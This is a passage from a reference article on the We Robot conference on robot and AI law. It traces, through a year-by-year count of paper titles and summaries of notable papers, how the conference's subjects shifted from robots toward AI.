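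The description no longer fits, even loosely. Miami has not hosted since 2021 and will not in 2027. No edition has taken place on the west coast since 2022, or anywhere in the United States since 2023, and Windsor is on neither coast. Of the hosts for 2026 and 2027, one is an association and the other is an ethics institute, so neither is a law school.

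## How the subjects changed from robots toward AI

People usually say that We Robot started with robots and drifted toward AI. Wendy Grossman put it bluntly in net.wars' *Insert a human* (2022): "Robots have stopped being robots." We can check this against the printed programmes, which list what people wrote about each year and weren't compiled to argue that the conference was heading in any particular direction.

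### The title count

This reference's own count, below, includes papers and talks in the main sessions but not posters, demonstrations, workshops, keynotes or special events. A title goes in the robot column if it has a word containing "robo", and in the AI column if it mentions AI, algorithms or machine learning. The table also gives the number of titles that belong in both columns.

| Year | Titles naming robots | Titles naming AI | Titles naming both | All titles |
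|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2013 (provisional) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2014 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 2015 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2016 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 2018 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 2019 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2020 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 2022 (provisional) | 5 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| 2023 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| 2025 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |

The table has no row for 2017, because no full programme is available, or for 2024, when no edition took place. Official programmes are also missing for 2013 and 2022. The 2013 row uses Robohub's list of the sessions that Calo and his committee ran. The 2022 row uses Skolerobot's *Flott tittel på en robotkonferanse, We Robot 2022, og interessant program* (2022), a Norwegian blog post that reproduces twelve paper titles. That list is incomplete, because the University of Washington School of Law announced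 fifteen speakers who have no paper on it.

Some titles needed a judgement call. Tech Policy Lab's *Watch We Robot 2015* (2015) lists that year's sessions by panel heading, so the count includes "Robot Economics", a discussion without a paper. The count leaves out two 2019 panels, "Robot/Human Handoffs" and "AI & Authorship", which also list no papers. Dropping the 2015 panel as well would leave eight robot titles out of eleven. Three of the 2012 talks had no discussant and were close to demonstrations. In 2026, "LLMs and the Collapse of Legal Indeterminacy" is left out of the AI column only because its title uses the abbreviation for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. None of these choices changes the overall trend.

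In the six editions counted up to 2018, 58 of 78 titles named robots and seven named AI. In the seven since then, 29 of 93 named robots and 47 named AI. More titles named robots than AI in every counted edition through 2019, though by only one title that year. AI led in 2020, lost the lead in 2021, and has led again since 2022. Most years had only ten to seventeen titles, so two or three papers can change a year's figures substantially, and the long-run trend matters more than any single year.

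### Hammers and crumple zones

The first paper at the first conference was "How Should the Law Think About Robots?", by the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart. They defined a robot as a constructed system that shows both physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. This definition excludes software without a body.

Richards and Smart were mainly worried about the "android fallacy", the mistake of treating a machine as a kind of person because it looks or behaves like one. A human in the next room may be steering a robot that seems to make its own decisions, and a bystander can't tell the difference. They therefore wanted lawmakers to think of a robot as a tool and focus on what it can do. Grossman took the title of her 2012 column, "A really fancy hammer with a gun", from Smart. Smart distinguished robots from other computers by saying "My iPhone can't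 stab me in my bed", a remark Grossman recalled in net.wars eleven years later.

Comparing a robot to a hammer is a useful corrective to science fiction, but the comparison fits less well once a machine learns from data, because its makers may not know in advance what it will do. Ryan Calo made this part of the definition of a robot in "Robotics and the New Cyberlaw", a paper for the 2014 edition. According to Robohub's *WeRobot2014 conference and the diffusion of robots into society* (2014), Calo identified three features that set robots apart for the law: embodiment, meaning that robots move and act in the world; "emergence", which covered machine learning and gradually increasing intelligence; and the social meaning that robots have for people. Calo was therefore already treating machine learning as legally important in a year when no title in the main sessions mentioned AI.

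In 2016 Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at Data & Society, introduced the idea that has probably lasted longest at We Robot. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure and protecting the technology's reputation. One of her cases was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, for which the pilots got much of the blame. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot had switched itself off. The crew, who were used to automation flying the plane, suddenly had to take over and lost control.

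Elish argued that blame tends to go to whoever was closest, even if that person had little real control, though she did not claim that operators are never at fault. We Robot returned to the paper in 2018, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, and Grossman later wrote in net.wars that Elish had predicted correctly. The paper counts as a robot title because its subtitle refers to "Human Robot Interaction", but most people would not call an airliner on autopilot a robot.

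The 2017 edition falls between these papers and the later ones on AI. The Centre for Law, Technology and Society's *The current and emerging legal, social, and ethical issues from robotics* (2017), an account by students who attended, mentions five papers, of which one refers to robots and one to AI. In the AI paper, Amanda Levendowski argued that copyright law can make AI biased by limiting the data developers may use to train it, and that a right of fair use would help. In the robot paper, Karen Levy and Meg Leta Jones looked at automated refereeing in tennis, football, golf and baseball.

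The students reported that this led to a discussion of why people dislike automated speeding tickets. A good baseball umpire widens the strike zone when one team is twenty runs ahead, to end the game sooner, and this kind of discretion is much harder to automate than the written rule. The robot here is a referee that applies rules mechanically, so the paper could just as well be about algorithms.

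### Doctors, bias and agents

By 2018 some of the conference's regulars were writing about AI that had no body. A. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau presented "When AIs Outperform Doctors" at Stanford. They argue that because malpractice law holds doctors to the accepted standard of care, a doctor who ignores machine learning risks a lawsuit once it demonstrably diagnoses a disease better than doctors do. Hospitals would then have a legal reason to rely on the machine and a financial reason to stop paying people to do the same job.

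The long-term danger is that if machines make most of the diagnoses, the records used to train future systems will consist mostly of machine diagnoses, and fewer doctors will be able to notice when something has gone wrong. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau therefore proposed changing the liability rules so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis. But if the machine is better, a doctor who overrules it will sometimes harm a patient, even if keeping doctors involved protects patients years from now.

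It also assumes that a doctor in the loop will help. In 2022 Margot Kaminski, Nicholson Price and Rebecca Crootof questioned this assumption in "Humans in the Loop". According to net.wars, they described a "MABA-MABA trap" (short for "Machines Are Better At / Men Are Better At"), in which policymakers see that people and machines have different strengths and insert a person into the system without deciding what that person is there to do. The result can be a more complex system with the best qualities of neither. In the discussion, the law professor Andrew Selbst said that what matters is the loop rather than the human. The two papers are compatible, and together they imply that a rule requiring a doctor's involvement would also need to specify the doctor's job.

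The 2020 edition had ten AI titles, and bias was one of the main subjects. In "Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias", Alice Xiang of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, examined a conflict between methods for reducing algorithmic bias and US anti-discrimination law. Most of these methods use information about race or sex, or something closely related to it, because engineers have to measure a disparity to correct it. The law, however, strongly favours decisions that ignore these characteristics. A company could therefore face more legal risk for correcting a biased system than for leaving it alone.

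Removing race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. Xiang looked for ways to make the technical methods fit the law better. The problem doesn't involve robots, and Richards and Smart's definition would have excluded the systems in question.

AI regulation had become a subject a year earlier. Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, argued that neither an "FDA for algorithms" nor a federal robotics commission would be a complete solution. By 2022 the remedies had become more specific. GeekWire's *Robot law* described a paper on algorithmic disgorgement, a remedy in which regulators order a company to destroy models it built with data obtained unfairly or deceptively. Christina Lee's paper "Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement", presented at Windsor in 2025, addressed the same remedy.

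In 2026 Veronica Paternolli and Calo presented "A Contingent Case for Negligence in Agentic AI". Agentic AI systems carry out tasks in many steps, with little supervision. Negligence is the part of the law under which people pay for harm that they could have prevented by taking reasonable care. It is hard to apply to an agent because neither its developer nor its user may have foreseen the step that caused the harm. The organisers had raised much the same problem about robots with emergent behaviour in the first call for papers in 2011. F. Patrick Hubbard's paper at the first edition was also about liability, for injuries caused by "sophisticated robots".

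### Grossman's account of the change

Grossman's columns help show a trend because they come from one observer with roughly the same interests each year. Her history of the conference in net.wars describes the 2012 conference as an attempt to say what difference robots make. In 2013 she imagined a robot dog that begs its owner for an upgraded subscription. In 2019 she wrote that the danger on the immediate horizon was "less robots, more the 'pile of math that does some stuff'" that people call AI. Her 2020 summary is about exploitation and bias in AI, and her 2025 summary is about the imbalances of power built into AI systems.

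In her 2022 column, she wrote that she kept hearing the phrase "sociotechnical systems", which means a technology together with the people and institutions around it. She saw this as the end of a long shift in attendees' thinking, from robots as independent mobile machines to partnerships between people and machines. One attendee asked whether a company that puts a pipeline through a community without its consent should send police drones to guard it, or put the pipeline somewhere else. On this view, it matters less whether the drone counts as a robot or as AI.

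Her reports and the title count both show a shift from robots toward AI, but they don't always match on timing. She later wrote in net.wars that the conference's gloomy period, concerned with AI systems that harm vulnerable people, came around 2018. In that year's programme, robot titles still outnumbered AI titles by eleven to four (We Robot, 2018).

Her account differs more sharply from the count for 2023, when, in her words, abstract AI "had swallowed the robots". Five of that year's eleven titles named robots, the highest share since 2018. But four of those five also named AI, and only "Regulating Police Robots" named robots without it (We Robot, 2023), so her impression was closer to the truth than the robot column is.

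### How far the titles can mislead

The shift was less sudden than the count suggests, because AI was present under other names from early on. Judge Curtis Karnow's 2013 paper appeared on the programme as "The Application of Traditional Tort Theory to Machine Learning", but when it was published in the book *Robot Law* three years later, "Embodied Machine Intelligence" had replaced "Machine Learning" in the title. Also in 2013, Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti presented a paper on implementing law in computer systems, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported. "When Robot Eyes Are Watching You", from 2014, is about the automated surveillance of communications, which doesn't require a robot in Richards and Smart's sense.

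The organisers were interested in AI early too. According to Legal Scholarship Blog's *We Robot 2015*, the first topic in that year's call was the effect of AI on civil liberties, including privacy, voting and equal protection. Yet none of the twelve titles that year mentioned AI. People working on such questions may have had other conferences to go to. Balkinization's *The Emerging Law of Algorithms, Robots* (2016) advertised We Robot alongside a separate conference at Yale on holding algorithms accountable. If so, part of the later increase came from We Robot attracting scholars who already worked on AI, rather than from its regulars taking up the subject.

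The return of robots in 2021 is partly due to how the papers were titled. Half of that year's fourteen titles mention neither robots nor AI, but several of those papers are about AI. One by Xiang covers privacy and fairness in computer vision, and Noam Kolt's "Predicting Consumer Contracts" tested whether a language model could understand the terms that companies ask customers to accept. The two papers with AI in their titles were on panels called "Field Robotics" and "Health Robotics".

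The count also leaves out a demonstration by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, which We Robot (2021) lists as "Societal Implications of Large Language Models" and which took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The titles of robot papers can be just as ambiguous. According to its We Robot abstract, *Prescribing Exploitation* is about robots for dementia care, but the risk it discusses comes from algorithms that adapt the robot's behaviour to each patient.

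The choice of host is a more serious problem for the count. AI titles have outnumbered robot titles only at editions held outside Miami, and Miami has not hosted since 2021, so the apparent change of subject could reflect the change of venue. Comparing editions at the same host helps to separate the two. At Miami, the share of titles naming robots rose from 73 percent in 2012 to 87 percent in 2014, then fell to 64, 40 and 36 percent at the next three editions there. At Washington, AI titles rose from none of twelve in 2015 to seven of twelve on the provisional list for 2022.

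For 2020, the University of Ottawa, that year's host, lists five papers whose first author worked or studied there, and four of them are among the ten AI titles. Without those five papers, AI would still have led by six titles to one. The host's interests can probably explain some of the swing in a single year, but they can't explain the whole trend.

Robots have also remained part of the conference. In 2022, according to The Columbian's *The AIs are here*, attendees could see the Amazon Astro, a 21-pound robot that follows its owner around the house. Michael Kolain, who had co-written a paper on police robot dogs, pointed out that a robot enforcing a ban on public drinking could not tell vodka from water.

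At least in 2022, some concerns also depended on a robot's presence. Daniella DiPaola told that year's audience about research with 75 children, who could choose a robot with no advertising, one that clearly labelled its advertisements, or one that slipped them into casual conversation. Net.wars reported that the children preferred the last because they felt it showed that the robot knew them. They did so even though they knew its makers had designed it to seem like a friend. In 2025, Clare Huntington's prize-winning paper was about "AI Companions" instead.

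Robots are more prominent in the newest programmes than the totals suggest. Windsor Law and We Robot list eleven papers that had a session to themselves in 2025 and 2026. Six of those titles named robots and four named AI, with one naming both. Most of the AI papers shared panels. The robot papers in Berlin covered police robots under the EU's AI Act, the environmental costs of robots, and who should own them. We Robot (2026) said the workshop the day before would cover "agentic AI, robot ethics, and beyond".

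The conference's official descriptions have changed more slowly than its papers. The *We Robot 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) still referred to "legal and policy questions relating to robots", although AI titles outnumbered robot titles by eight to three at the 2025 conference. The Institute for Ethics in AI has widened the description for 2027 to "robots and other emergent digital technologies".

The two *Robot Law* books are poor evidence of whether the subjects changed. The first, from 2016, drew mostly on papers from the years when robots dominated the programme. The second, from 2025, has the same title, but editors and publishers have an obvious reason to keep a name readers recognise.
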